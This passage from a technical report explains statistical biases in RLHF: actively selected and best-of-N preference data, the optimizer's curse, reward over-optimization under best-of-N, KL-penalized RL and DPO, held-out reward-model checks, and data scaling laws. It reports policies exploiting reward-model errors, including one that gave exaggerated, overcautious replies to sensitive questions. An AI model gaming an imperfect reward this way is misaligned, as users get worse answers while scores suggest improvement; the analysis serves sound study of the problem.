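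Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, also selected for large gaps but found little or no benefit. They chose the prompts on which a chatbot's responses varied most, then the response pairs with the largest gap in the chatbot's implied reward. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection. The clearest benefit was for a 2-billion-parameter model trained to be harmless. With one of the judges, its accuracy on general benchmarks stayed level under active selection but fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection (standard deviation 15.9), because some runs collapsed.

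The variety of the candidates probably explains much of the difference between these two results. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 models of very different quality, so a selection rule could find a strong response and a weak one for most prompts. Oh and colleagues drew all candidates from the chatbot under training, so the candidates differed less. Gleave and Irving likewise had to use existing pairs of summaries, and they note that newly written pairs might have been more informative. How much a model has already learned also matters. A small network with almost no prior training can gain a lot from 60 well-chosen comparisons, while a pretrained language model already has useful features and may learn from almost any pair.

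*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports gains in ranking and chatbot quality, which are not evidence of better calibration. When two responses differ greatly in quality, a judge usually prefers the expected one. Training on nearly unanimous labels tends to widen the gaps between scores, so a reward model trained on these pairs needs a calibration check on ordinary pairs.

### How selected data bias later estimates

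When a reward model is used to select its own training comparisons, they are no longer a random sample. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) studies a simple version of this problem, in which an experimenter repeatedly samples from several options and favours those that have done well so far. The paper proves that the observed average of each option is then biased downward or, at best, unbiased.

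Choosing which responses to compare again based on early results can bias their estimated win rates downward, because responses with low early results are less likely to get the further comparisons that would tend to correct them. Suppose responses 1 and 2 have true win rates of 70% and 60% against a reference response. A labeller compares each with the reference once, then compares the one that did better with the reference again, with ties going to response 1. Response 1 misses its second comparison only if it lost and response 2 won, which has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Its average then stays at 0, when a second comparison would have raised it to 0.35 on average, so the bias is −0.18 × 0.35 = −0.063. Nie and colleagues give the general formula for this bias as −½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the true win rates. For response 2, the bias is −½μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁) = −0.036.

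Collecting extra votes on near-ties, by contrast, pushes the estimates away from one half and makes the model over-confident. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 70% of the time, and each such pair gets three votes. If the votes are split, the developer collects three more, but if they are unanimous, the developer treats the pair as settled. The average share of votes for A is then 74.2% instead of 70%, because pairs that are unanimous by chance get no further votes to correct them.

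The error is largest when the model estimates each pair separately. Each vote still has a 70% chance of favouring A, so a model that pools votes from thousands of similar pairs would recover the right rate. A Bayesian estimate with the correct model and prior would also be unaffected, because the choice of pairs depends only on data the estimate already includes. Reward models fall between separate estimation and full pooling, since they share features across pairs but have little data about some kinds of response.

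Filtering comparisons after they are labelled does more lasting damage. Suppose a developer drops a comparison as mislabelled if the model scores the rejected response more than 1 point above the chosen one. For pairs with a gap of 1.2, this removes every vote from the 23% of labellers in the minority. The remaining votes are unanimous, so further training pushes the gap towards infinity, and collecting more comparisons does not help. If the model doubles every gap, the same happens to pairs with a true gap of 0.6, where the minority is 35%.

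Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweight pairs by their measured effect instead of the score gap. They sample many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and record how the loss on each training pair covaries with the loss on parts of a benchmark. From this they calculate which weights should produce a desired change, then retrain. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where style favours the right answer. They also traced a loss of accuracy on safety questions to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by removing them. Because they set the weights using their main test benchmark, the 1.4-point drop on RewardBench 2 is a more independent measure of how much reweighting hurts performance.

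Selection also undermines the resampling checks described earlier. A bootstrap sample contains only comparisons the developer selected, but a fresh first batch would have led the developer to select different ones. The developer would have to repeat the whole selection process for each resample to imitate fresh sampling, and that requires labels for pairs nobody selected. Half-data extrapolation has a similar problem, because a random half of the selected data differs from what the selection rule would have chosen if it were limited to half as many comparisons.

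A test set drawn from the selected comparisons also gives an imprecise estimate of scale. In the earlier example with gaps of 0.5 and 2, the calibration slope had a standard error of 0.057 when estimated from 1,000 random pairs. With 1,000 near-ties whose gaps are all about 0.2, the standard error is 0.32, so the developer could not tell a slope of 0.8 from a slope of 1.

### Preference data built by best-of-N sampling

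A common way to build comparisons is to sample N responses to a prompt, mark the best one as chosen and pair it with another of the N. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) derive the reward function that a Bradley-Terry model learns from such data. In their simplest case, the rejected response is instead an independent sample from the same source. The learned reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often a response is chosen to how often it is sampled, plus a constant for each prompt.

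Let F(A) be the share of sampled responses that are no better than A. If each individual response is rare, the learned gap between A and B is approximately

(N − 1) × ln(F(A)/F(B))

The ranking is correct, but the size of the reward gap between responses depends on N. The predicted probability that a response at the 90th percentile beats one at the 50th is 64% with N = 2, 85% with N = 4 and 99.98% with N = 16, even though human preferences are the same in all three cases. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of the wrong gap more precise. Rescaling the rewards by one factor may not fix the problem, because with any N the gap between the 50th and 10th percentiles is 2.7 times as large as that between the 90th and 50th, which need not match how people judge those differences.

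Developers usually take the rejected response from the same N candidates, choosing it at random or taking the worst. The better response then wins every comparison, so the data are separable. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the developer limits the scores, the gaps approach those of the independent case as N grows.

A larger N helps with ranking because wider gaps make an error in the scores less likely to reverse a pair. But more of the comparisons then involve the very best responses, so the model learns less about those in the middle. In a simulation, N = 2 matched or beat larger values from 8,192 comparisons upwards, and with 131,072 it was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2, and larger datasets did not reverse the advantage. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N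 when labels are scarce and a small one when they are cheap.

If an early reward model, rather than a person, picks the best response, the scale of its rewards does not matter because the choice uses only their ranking. However, the model will repeatedly choose a response it overrates, and the next model will learn that error from labels that all agree.

### Safeguards

Before selecting any comparisons, the developer should set aside a random test set of new prompts with ordinary response pairs and use it to measure the calibration slope after every round. The developer should also use a separate random set to rescale the scores before applying any rule that depends on their scale.

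A share of each round's labels, perhaps a fifth, should go to randomly chosen pairs, so that some labels fall on pairs where the model is overconfident. The random pairs also help test the selection method. If a model trained only on random pairs does as well as one trained on the same number of selected pairs, the selection is not worth the effort.

Weighting each comparison by one over its probability of being selected can in principle undo the selection, but it wastes most of the data. Suppose each label goes to the top-ranked of 16 candidates 80% of the time and to a random one otherwise. The top candidate then has a selection probability of 81%, and each of the others has 1.25%, so a label on any other candidate gets 65 times the weight of a label on the top one. The effective sample size of 4,096 labels is about 870, hardly more than the 820 random labels alone. In simulations by Nie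 and colleagues, this weighting raised the mean squared error to between 2.4 and 4 times that of the uncorrected averages.

Their preferred correction adds known random noise to the selection rule and fits a likelihood that accounts for it. It removed at least 82% of the bias in their short experiments and also reduced the squared error, but the developer has to plan for it before collecting data. Zhao and Jun use a simpler method that needs more labels. Their confidence bounds hold only if the choice of pairs does not depend on the labels used in the fit, so their main algorithm collects fresh labels for all the selected pairs and fits the final model only to those labels.

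Whatever the method, for every comparison the developer should record the candidates, their scores, the selection probabilities and the round. Without that record, someone who later trains on the dataset cannot tell which pairs came from a random sample.

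## Why an optimized policy looks better than it is

When a developer optimizes a policy against a reward model, the policy's average score from that model overstates its quality. This happens even if every score is unbiased, because optimization favours responses that the model happens to score too high. Picking the highest-scoring of a few responses is enough to cause the effect.

### The highest of several scores

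Suppose N responses have unbiased scores, so that each response's score equals its true reward on average over training sets. In any one training set, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best response, so on average it is at least as high as that response's true reward. The response with the highest score can't have a higher true reward than the best response. Its score is therefore too high on average, unless the same response gets the highest score in every training set.

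In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in decision analysis. In one simulation, a decision maker chooses among three options whose estimated values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Disappointment is the chosen option's estimated value minus its true value.

| Distance between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment |
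|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007). The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a distance of 1 because of a simulation error. According to the corrected figures, a decision maker who finds the best option almost three times in four still overestimates its value by half a standard deviation. More options increase the disappointment, and with 30 equally good ones, the highest estimate is about two standard deviations too high.

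### How the optimism shrinks with more data

Suppose responses C and D each beat a reference response half the time. If labellers compare each with the reference once, the higher of the two observed win rates averages 75%. It averages 63.7% with four comparisons each and 57.0% with 16.

*Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Mak, Morton and Wood, 1999) proves that this kind of optimism does not grow, on average, with the sample size. Leaving out each of n + 1 rounds of votes in turn gives n + 1 datasets of n rounds, and a response's overall win rate is the average of its win rates in them. The highest overall win rate therefore cannot exceed the average of the highest win rates in the smaller datasets. So optimism with n + 1 rounds is, on average, no greater than with n.

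The proof works for any set of options, but it requires each estimate to be an unbiased average of independent observations. Reward scores don't meet this requirement, so adding a comparison to the training set could increase the optimism, for example by lengthening training and widening all the gaps between scores.

How fast the optimism shrinks with more data depends on the kind of choice. In the example of C and D, which are exactly tied, quadrupling the data roughly halves the optimism, so it falls like 1/√n. When the developer chooses a quantity that can be adjusted smoothly, the optimism is usually of order 1/n. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) analyses this case.

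For example, suppose a developer chooses a length x for answers, users' preferred lengths ξ have variance σ², and a user's satisfaction is −½(x − ξ)². The best choice for a sample of n users is their average preferred length. With that choice, average satisfaction is −½σ²(1 − 1/n) for the sample and −½σ²(1 + 1/n) for new users. The best possible value, −½σ², lies halfway between. Half of the gap arises because the sample estimate is higher than the best possible value, and the other half because the chosen length is slightly wrong for the whole population.

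These rates apply to large samples and do not guarantee a small bias in practice. Dentcheva and Lin (2021), in *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization*, report that in many of their numerical tests the bias shrank slowly and could still be significant with large samples.

### Best-of-16

Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The scores then have variance 1.25 and standard deviation 1.118.

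The highest of 16 draws from a standard Gaussian distribution averages 1.766, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.766 × 1.118, or 1.97. As with the score gaps earlier, the average true reward at any score is the score divided by 1.25. The chosen response therefore has an average true reward of 1.58, and the remaining 0.39 of its average score is error.

If four times as many comparisons cut the error variance to 0.0625, the highest score averages 1.82 and that response's true reward averages 1.71. The difference falls from 0.39 to 0.11, almost in proportion to the error variance. It falls faster than in the tied example because the responses now differ in quality, and smaller errors less often determine which one scores highest.

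| Responses sampled | Perfect scores: true reward | Error variance 0.25: score | Error variance 0.25: true reward | Error variance 0.0625: score | Error variance 0.0625: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 2.58 | 2.43 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 3.34 | 3.14 |

The disappointment grows with N, but the true reward never falls, because a higher score always means a higher true reward on average. Sampling more responses raises the winning score, and in this model 80% of every increase is real. (A real reward model cannot supply unlimited gains, since, as Aouad and colleagues prove, the number of comparisons also limits the reward that optimization can achieve.)

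Multiplying all scores by 0.8, the factor found earlier for score gaps, would remove the overestimate without changing which response scores highest. A single factor would not be enough if some responses had larger errors than others, as rarely compared responses do.

### When true reward falls

True reward falls as N grows only if the responses with the very highest scores are worse than those with high scores. One rare kind of bad response that the reward model greatly overrates is enough to cause this. Suppose the model scores 999 responses in 1,000 perfectly, with true rewards distributed as before, but gives the remaining one a score of 5 when its true reward is −2. The bad response is selected whenever it is among the N samples, which happens 1.6% of the time with N = 16, 9.5% with N = 100 and 63% with N = 1,000. The average true reward therefore rises from 1.71 at N = 16 to 2.08 at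 N = 100, then falls to −0.07 at N = 1,000.

A calibration check on ordinary pairs would hardly notice this fault. Only about six of 3,000 random test pairs would contain a bad response.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a similar case exactly, with a handful of possible outputs and N up to 4,096. When the proxy reward overrates outputs that are initially rare and poor, the true reward under best-of-N rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. When the largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start. An early rise in quality is therefore a sign that overrated outputs are rare, not that there are none.

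### Policies trained with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not pick a single winner, but the argument is almost the same. Let π₀ be the starting policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus β times its KL divergence from π₀. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the standard solution, in which each response y has a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Substituting this into the objective gives the highest value that any policy can reach:

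V(r) = β ln Σ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

where the sum runs over all possible responses to the prompt.

For any fixed policy, the objective is a straight-line function of the rewards, because the KL term does not depend on them. V is the maximum of these functions over all policies, so it is convex, meaning it curves upward. The value a developer calculates from noisy but unbiased scores therefore overstates the best achievable value on average. Subtracting the starting policy's average reward to fix the arbitrary offset does not remove this bias, because that average is also a straight-line function of the rewards.

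The earlier pair, A and B, has a true gap of 1.2 and a fitted gap that is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2.2. In this example, the starting policy gives the two responses equal probability and β is 1. The table shows the policy that training produces for each fitted gap, and its value after subtracting the penalty and the starting policy's average reward.

| Fitted gap | Probability of A | Value calculated from the scores | True value |
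|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.512 | 0.112 |
| Average of the two | 0.725 | 0.258 | 0.083 |
| 1.2 (correct) | 0.769 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

The calculated value averages three times the true one because errors in the fitted gap do not cancel. When the fitted gap is too small, the policy barely moves, so the calculated value is only slightly too low. When the gap is too large, the policy moves a long way, and the calculated value is too high by a much larger amount.

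When errors are small compared with β, the rule of half the curvature times the variance applies here too. The calculated value is about D/(2β) above the best achievable value, and the true value is about the same amount below it, where D is the average variance of the errors across the responses the best policy would give. In the example, D is 0.178, so the rule gives 0.089 on each side. The actual figures are 0.088 and 0.087. Halving the KL penalty roughly doubles the disappointment if D stays the same.

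With the Gaussian rewards of the best-of-16 example and β = 1, the trained policy has an average score of 1.25, an average true reward of 1.00 and a KL divergence of 0.63. With an error variance of 0.0625, the average score falls to 1.06 and the KL divergence to 0.53, but the true reward is still 1.00. The policy therefore moves further with the noisier reward model for the same gain in true reward. In this setting too, the score overstates the true reward, but optimizing harder by lowering β still raises the true reward in both cases.

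For true acceptability to fall, the reward scores must have a different pattern of errors. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the starting policy gives two responses a probability of 49% each and a third response 2%. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the third has the highest reward score. The starting policy's average acceptability is 0.74. As β approaches zero, the policy gives the third response almost every time, and average acceptability falls toward 0.4.

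### The effect of the scale of the scores

Multiplying every score by 1.5 raises the reported score in best-of-N sampling but doesn't change which sample is selected. In the best-of-16 example, the reported score rises from 1.97 to 2.96, while the true reward stays at 1.58.

Under a KL penalty, the policy depends on r/β, so multiplying the reward by 1.5 has the same effect as dividing β by 1.5. In the two-response example, with a gap of 1.2 and β = 1, this raises the probability of A from 0.769 to 0.858. In the Gaussian example, the KL divergence grows by a factor of 1.5², from 0.63 to 1.41. The average true reward rises from 1.00 to 1.50, but the average score on the inflated scale is 2.81.

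The amount of training data can therefore change how far a policy moves even if the developer keeps β fixed. In the invented size sweep, the calibration slope was 1.60 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.92 after one pass over 32,000. The same β acts like 1.60β with the first reward model and 0.92β with the second. If the models differed only in scale and the scores were Gaussian, the second would move the policy three times as far in KL divergence. To find out which reward model is better, a developer should compare the resulting policies at the same KL divergence or rescale both reward models before training the policies.

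Some training programs divide rewards by their standard deviation before subtracting the penalty. This removes the effect of scale but makes the effective penalty depend on how widely the scores vary.

### Direct preference optimization

With a separate reward model, the developer can correct the scale of the scores before optimizing. Direct preference optimization leaves no such opportunity, because it fits the policy to the comparisons and derives the reward from the policy. The fitted gap between A and B is

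z = β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π₀(B))

and the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss for this gap. Any error in z is therefore also an error in the policy, magnified by 1/β. With β = 0.1, a fitted gap of 1.2 means that training has multiplied the ratio of A's probability to B's by e^12, or about 160,000. A gap of 1.8 means a factor of e^18, or 66 million.

The penalty gives no protection when all the labels for a pair agree. The best-fitting gap is then infinite for every value of β, so unlimited training would drive the losing response's probability towards zero relative to the winner's.

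The developer can still rescale the implied gaps afterwards, but only by changing the policy. Multiplying the gaps by a factor a requires sampling from a policy proportional to π₀^(1−a) × π^a, which a language model can only approximate because it generates text one token at a time. Alternatively, the developer can retrain with a larger β or for fewer steps.

The implied reward, β ln(π/π₀), also cannot be used to judge whether the policy has improved. Its average over the trained policy's responses is β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, which is never negative, while its average over the starting policy's responses is never positive. The trained policy would therefore score higher even if the preference labels were random.

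### Scoring with a second reward model

A developer can measure some of the optimism with a second reward model that played no part in the optimization:

1. Split the comparisons into two random halves by prompt, and train a reward model on each half with the same settings.
2. Score a fixed set of ordinary responses with both models, and subtract each model's average from all its scores.
3. Optimize a policy against the first model, saving copies along the way.
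4. Have each copy answer held-out prompts, and score the answers with both models.
5. Plot both average scores against KL divergence.
6. Repeat with the models' roles reversed.

If the two models' errors are independent and unbiased, the second model will not systematically overrate the responses that the first one scores highly, so its average score is a fair estimate of their true reward. Optimization should stop, at the latest, when the second model's score stops rising.

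Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran this experiment in the chat assistant project described earlier. They split about 140,000 comparisons into halves of about 70,000 and trained reward models of all seven sizes on each half. They then trained policies of the same sizes, once against the largest reward model from the first half and once against a reward model of the policy's own size. They scored the resulting policies with all the reward models from the second half.

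In every case the two scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the second model giving the lower score. In one plotted run, the scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues conclude that reward models become less reliable at higher scores and that larger reward models are more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest one.

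They set β to only 0.001. The KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points, and they suspect it was unnecessary. How far these policies moved therefore depended more on the length of training than on the penalty.

Errors of constant size would not produce this late divergence. In the Gaussian model, the second score stays the same fraction of the first throughout optimization. Close agreement followed by divergence suggests that the models' separate errors were small on ordinary responses and grew as the policy moved towards responses unlike the training data. The experiment used only one dataset size, so it does not show how many comparisons would have postponed the divergence.

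Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues found that one such policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had seen few examples.

### Half the data makes a weaker reward model

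The check measures the optimism of a model trained on half the data, which is less accurate than the final model. Suppose the error variance is 0.25 with all the comparisons and 0.5 with half of them. With best-of-16 sampling, the first half-data model gives its chosen responses an average score of 2.16. The second gives the same responses an average of 1.44, which is also their average true reward, so the first model's scores are 0.72 too high. With the full-data model, the scores of the chosen responses would be only 0.39 too high, and their average true reward would be 1.58.

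A rough correction is to subtract half the measured difference from the full model's score. This gives 1.97 − 0.36 = 1.61, close to the true value of 1.58. The correction assumes that doubling the data halves the error variance and that the optimization is equally strong in both cases.

Iyengar and colleagues describe the same pessimism in cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for evaluation. In a simulated portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, the usual in-sample estimate was too optimistic and five-fold cross-validation was too pessimistic, even though each fit used 80% of the data. Their method, which calculates the bias from a formula, came close to the true values. It requires a decision rule that changes smoothly with a modest number of parameters, so it does not directly apply to a fine-tuned language model.

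The scale of the scores can also mislead. Suppose the developer rescales both half-data models so that their predictions are calibrated on random pairs. In the Gaussian example, this multiplies their scores by about 0.67. The first model's average for the chosen responses becomes 1.44 and the second model's becomes 0.96. The first is correct and the second is too low, but the gap between them looks like over-optimization. The second model's score is most useful for checking whether it is still rising as optimization continues.

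### Errors that both halves share

Like the members of an ensemble, the two reward models usually start from the same pretrained model and use the same labellers. If both overrate long answers, the second model will also score the policy higher as it learns to write longer ones. Suppose both models share half of the 0.5 error variance in the last example. The second model then gives the chosen responses an average of 1.80 instead of 1.44, and the check reveals only half of the optimism. Bai and colleagues likewise call their experiments inconclusive because the two models may fail in the same way.

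*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that fitting the evaluation model to separate data does not guarantee a fair evaluation. In the paper's simplest example, an outcome rises steadily with the level of a treatment, peaks, and then drops to zero at the maximum level. If the peak is at 95% of the maximum, a straight line through the origin fits well, with a typical error of 13% of the peak value. The line predicts that the maximum level is best, at 97.5% of the peak value, but the true result there is zero. Two such models fitted to separate samples, however large, would make the same prediction.

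A penalty on the weights can create a shared error even when the model has the right form. In another of their examples, people's outcomes depend on a personal trait and not on which of two places they live in. Almost everyone in the data lives in the second place, so the data provide little evidence about whether the trait helps everywhere or only there. Ridge regression assigns half of the effect to each explanation, so it predicts a gain from matching people to places. A model trained on a separate sample splits the effect in the same way and appears to confirm the gain. Reward models could make a similar mistake if nearly all the careful answers in the comparisons were also long. A penalty would divide the credit between care and length, and models trained on separate halves of the data would both reward padding.

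Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to 43 places in the United States, in a setup where no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. Models trained on 33,000 past cases still predicted gains of around 60%. Evaluating the assignments with models trained on bootstrap samples removed most of the false gain for one type of model, some of it for another and none for a third. Bootstrap samples overlap with the original data, so this is a weaker test than using separate halves. However, the third type seems to have failed because its form was wrong, which separate data would not fix.

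### Comparing the policy's own responses

Fresh human comparisons avoid the errors of both reward models. Labellers compare responses from the optimized and starting policies to the same new prompts, and the developer checks the optimized policy's win rate against the reward model's prediction. The predicted win rate should be the average of the predicted win probabilities across all pairs, because calculating it from the average reward gap usually gives a higher number. With 400 independent comparisons, the 95% interval for the win rate is about ±5 percentage points.

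Bai and colleagues made such a comparison for their final policies, and the reward model's scores considerably overestimated the crowdworkers' preferences. Part of this discrepancy came from differences in what was judged rather than from over-optimization. The reward model had scored single replies in conversations begun by other models, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies being compared. Scoring the crowdworkers' conversations with the reward model removed a significant part of the discrepancy. Counting only which output scored higher, and ignoring by how much, made little difference, so rescaling the scores would not have removed the rest.

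The new labels can also improve the next reward model, because they cover the high-scoring responses that the original data lacked. Bai and colleagues tested this with two training sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only responses from the starting policy, and the other was an equal mixture of those responses, best-of-N samples, and responses from optimized policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

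## How much optimization a given number of comparisons can support

Training a reward model on more comparisons allows more optimization against it before responses start to get worse, but this limit rises slowly. By the best current estimate, the achievable improvement grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Penalizing uncertain rewards allows further optimization, provided the uncertainty estimates are roughly accurate.

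### The 2022 data sweep

Gao and colleagues used their gold-label simulation to measure how far optimization can go. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its responses with the 6-billion-parameter gold model.

They plotted gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N sampling, they took this divergence to be ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. Two curves fitted the results:

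best-of-N: gold reward = √KL × (α − γ√KL)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = √KL × (α − γ ln √KL)

Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and γ measures how fast the proxy's errors undo the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

The best-of-N curve peaks where √KL = α/(2γ). With invented values of α = 1 and γ = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. If a better reward model lowers γ to 0.15, the peak rises to 1.67, but reaching it takes about 180,000 samples.

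Gao and colleagues used proxies with 12 million parameters for the data sweep. More comparisons gave a higher gold reward and less over-optimization, but α and γ did not follow the kind of clean law in the number of comparisons that they followed in the size of the reward model. Extra passes over the same data did not raise the gold reward and barely changed the test loss, which was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four. After one pass over 8,000 comparisons, the test loss was 0.655.

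A stopping point measured with one optimization method does not carry over to another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. Policy size mattered less to the stopping point, since a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, although it gained less from optimization. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence, so it acted like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

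### A law in the number of comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for the effect of data. They start from a simplified model:

- The gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s.
- Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how much the comparisons for one prompt reveal about others.
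- Labellers judge M pairs, which the developer chose without knowing the rewards.
- A policy sees all the labels and picks a response. Its average KL divergence from a starting policy that ignores rewards is at most K, the KL budget.

However the developer uses the labels, the policy's average improvement over the starting policy satisfies

improvement ≤ s × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

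The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL budget, it uses a standard inequality that limits how far an average can move when the distribution moves by a given KL divergence. For Gaussian rewards and any positive number t, the inequality gives

improvement ≤ K/t + ts²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K).

The data limit arises because M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those brings no improvement on average. Even with the exact reward of every compared response, a policy could do no better than pick the best of them. The highest of m Gaussian draws is on average at most s√(2 ln m) above the mean, and setting m = 2pM gives the data limit apart from the added 1.

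Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this bound. The developer takes about √(2M) responses and has labellers compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking if the labels contain no noise. The policy then draws up to e^K of the suitable responses at random and picks the highest-ranked. With a large budget and plenty of data, the improvement approaches the same formula with ln(p√(2M)) in place of ln(1 + 2pM). Since ln √M is half of ln M, the two limits differ by a factor of at most about √2. If the labels are noisy, the responses can be ranked by their share of wins, and the improvement grows in the same way once there are enough comparisons.

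The table shows the ceiling set by the data, in standard deviations of the gold reward. The second column gives the KL budget beyond which optimization cannot raise the bound.

| Comparisons | Useful KL budget, p = 1 | Ceiling, p = 1 | Ceiling, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 6,000 | 9.4 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 30,000 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

When prompts overlap fully, using 500 times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by only 37%. Raising it by one more standard deviation would take about 86 million comparisons.

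To test the law, the researchers took 1,000 prompts from LMArena and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter chatbot. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled 300 separate pairs per prompt. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each trained proxy, they found the value of N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward on new prompts. They then checked which function of M best predicted this peak.

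With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, ln M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. √ln M explained at least 94.7% in all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the peak grows much more slowly than √M.

### How far to trust the law

The evidence for √ln M over ln M is much weaker. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, √ln M fitted significantly better. With the smallest proxy and noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant in any of the four tests with that proxy. The two curves are hard to tell apart in this range because, if they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ between those points by at most about 4% of the total rise. Extrapolating from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons, however, would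 add 59% of the original rise under √ln M and 74% under ln M.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the number of comparisons, because the number of prompts grew too, from two to 1,000. The law might describe the benefit of more varied prompts, so a developer who adds comparisons to the same prompts might gain less.

More basically, the theory does not describe how these reward models succeed. They did better with more data because they learned features that carry over to new responses, whereas in the theory, comparisons are informative only about the responses they contain. All the test responses were new answers to new prompts, so, read literally, the theory predicts no improvement. The training pairs also had no responses in common. In the theory, such pairs show only which response won each comparison, and picking a winner gains 0.56 standard deviations however many pairs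 there are.

The KL budget creates another mismatch. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of 8.0, which limits the improvement to 4.0 standard deviations. With full overlap, the KL limit falls below the data limit at about 1,500 comparisons, so the bound stops rising there. For the data limit to apply up to 300,000 comparisons, the overlap p would have to be below about 0.5%. Nobody measured p, so the law supports a general shape for the relationship between comparisons and optimization, but not a particular budget for a given number of comparisons.

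Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a different approach that suggests the same shape without this assumption about new responses. They define a policy's coverage, C, as the average over its responses of how many times more likely it makes them than the starting policy does. For best-of-N, C is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. If the reward model has mean squared error ε² on the starting policy's responses, the policy's average score can overstate its true reward by at most

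√(C × ε²)

Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method falls short of a policy with coverage C by at least a quarter of this amount. In the earlier best-of-16 example, where the error variance was 0.25, the limit is 1.44. The actual overstatement was only 0.39, because the errors were independent and Gaussian.

If ε² falls in proportion to 1/M, then N can grow in proportion to M without raising the limit on the overstatement. Since the best of N Gaussian rewards grows like √(2 ln N), the achievable reward again grows like √ln M. Ten times as many comparisons would allow ten times as many samples, or about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. This is only a rough argument, because the error of a fine-tuned reward model may fall more slowly than 1/M, and errors that the labellers share do not fall.

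The 2026 experiments have other limits. The labels came from a model, so the results leave out human mistakes and changing opinions. The gold rewards for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined were not quite Gaussian, with fewer very good responses than very bad ones. Instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning, they reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses by e^(score/β), the solution that such training aims for. Actual training can produce responses that would never appear among 8,192 samples, and a reward model is most likely to misjudge those responses.

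The reported peaks also assume that the developer knows when to stop optimizing, since the researchers found them by looking at the gold reward. The theory doesn't show when to stop, because stopping late does no harm in its construction. Its proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the labels. These scores are already shrunk by the right amount, so optimizing them never lowers the gold reward on average. Real reward models lack this property, so developers try to correct their scores for uncertainty.

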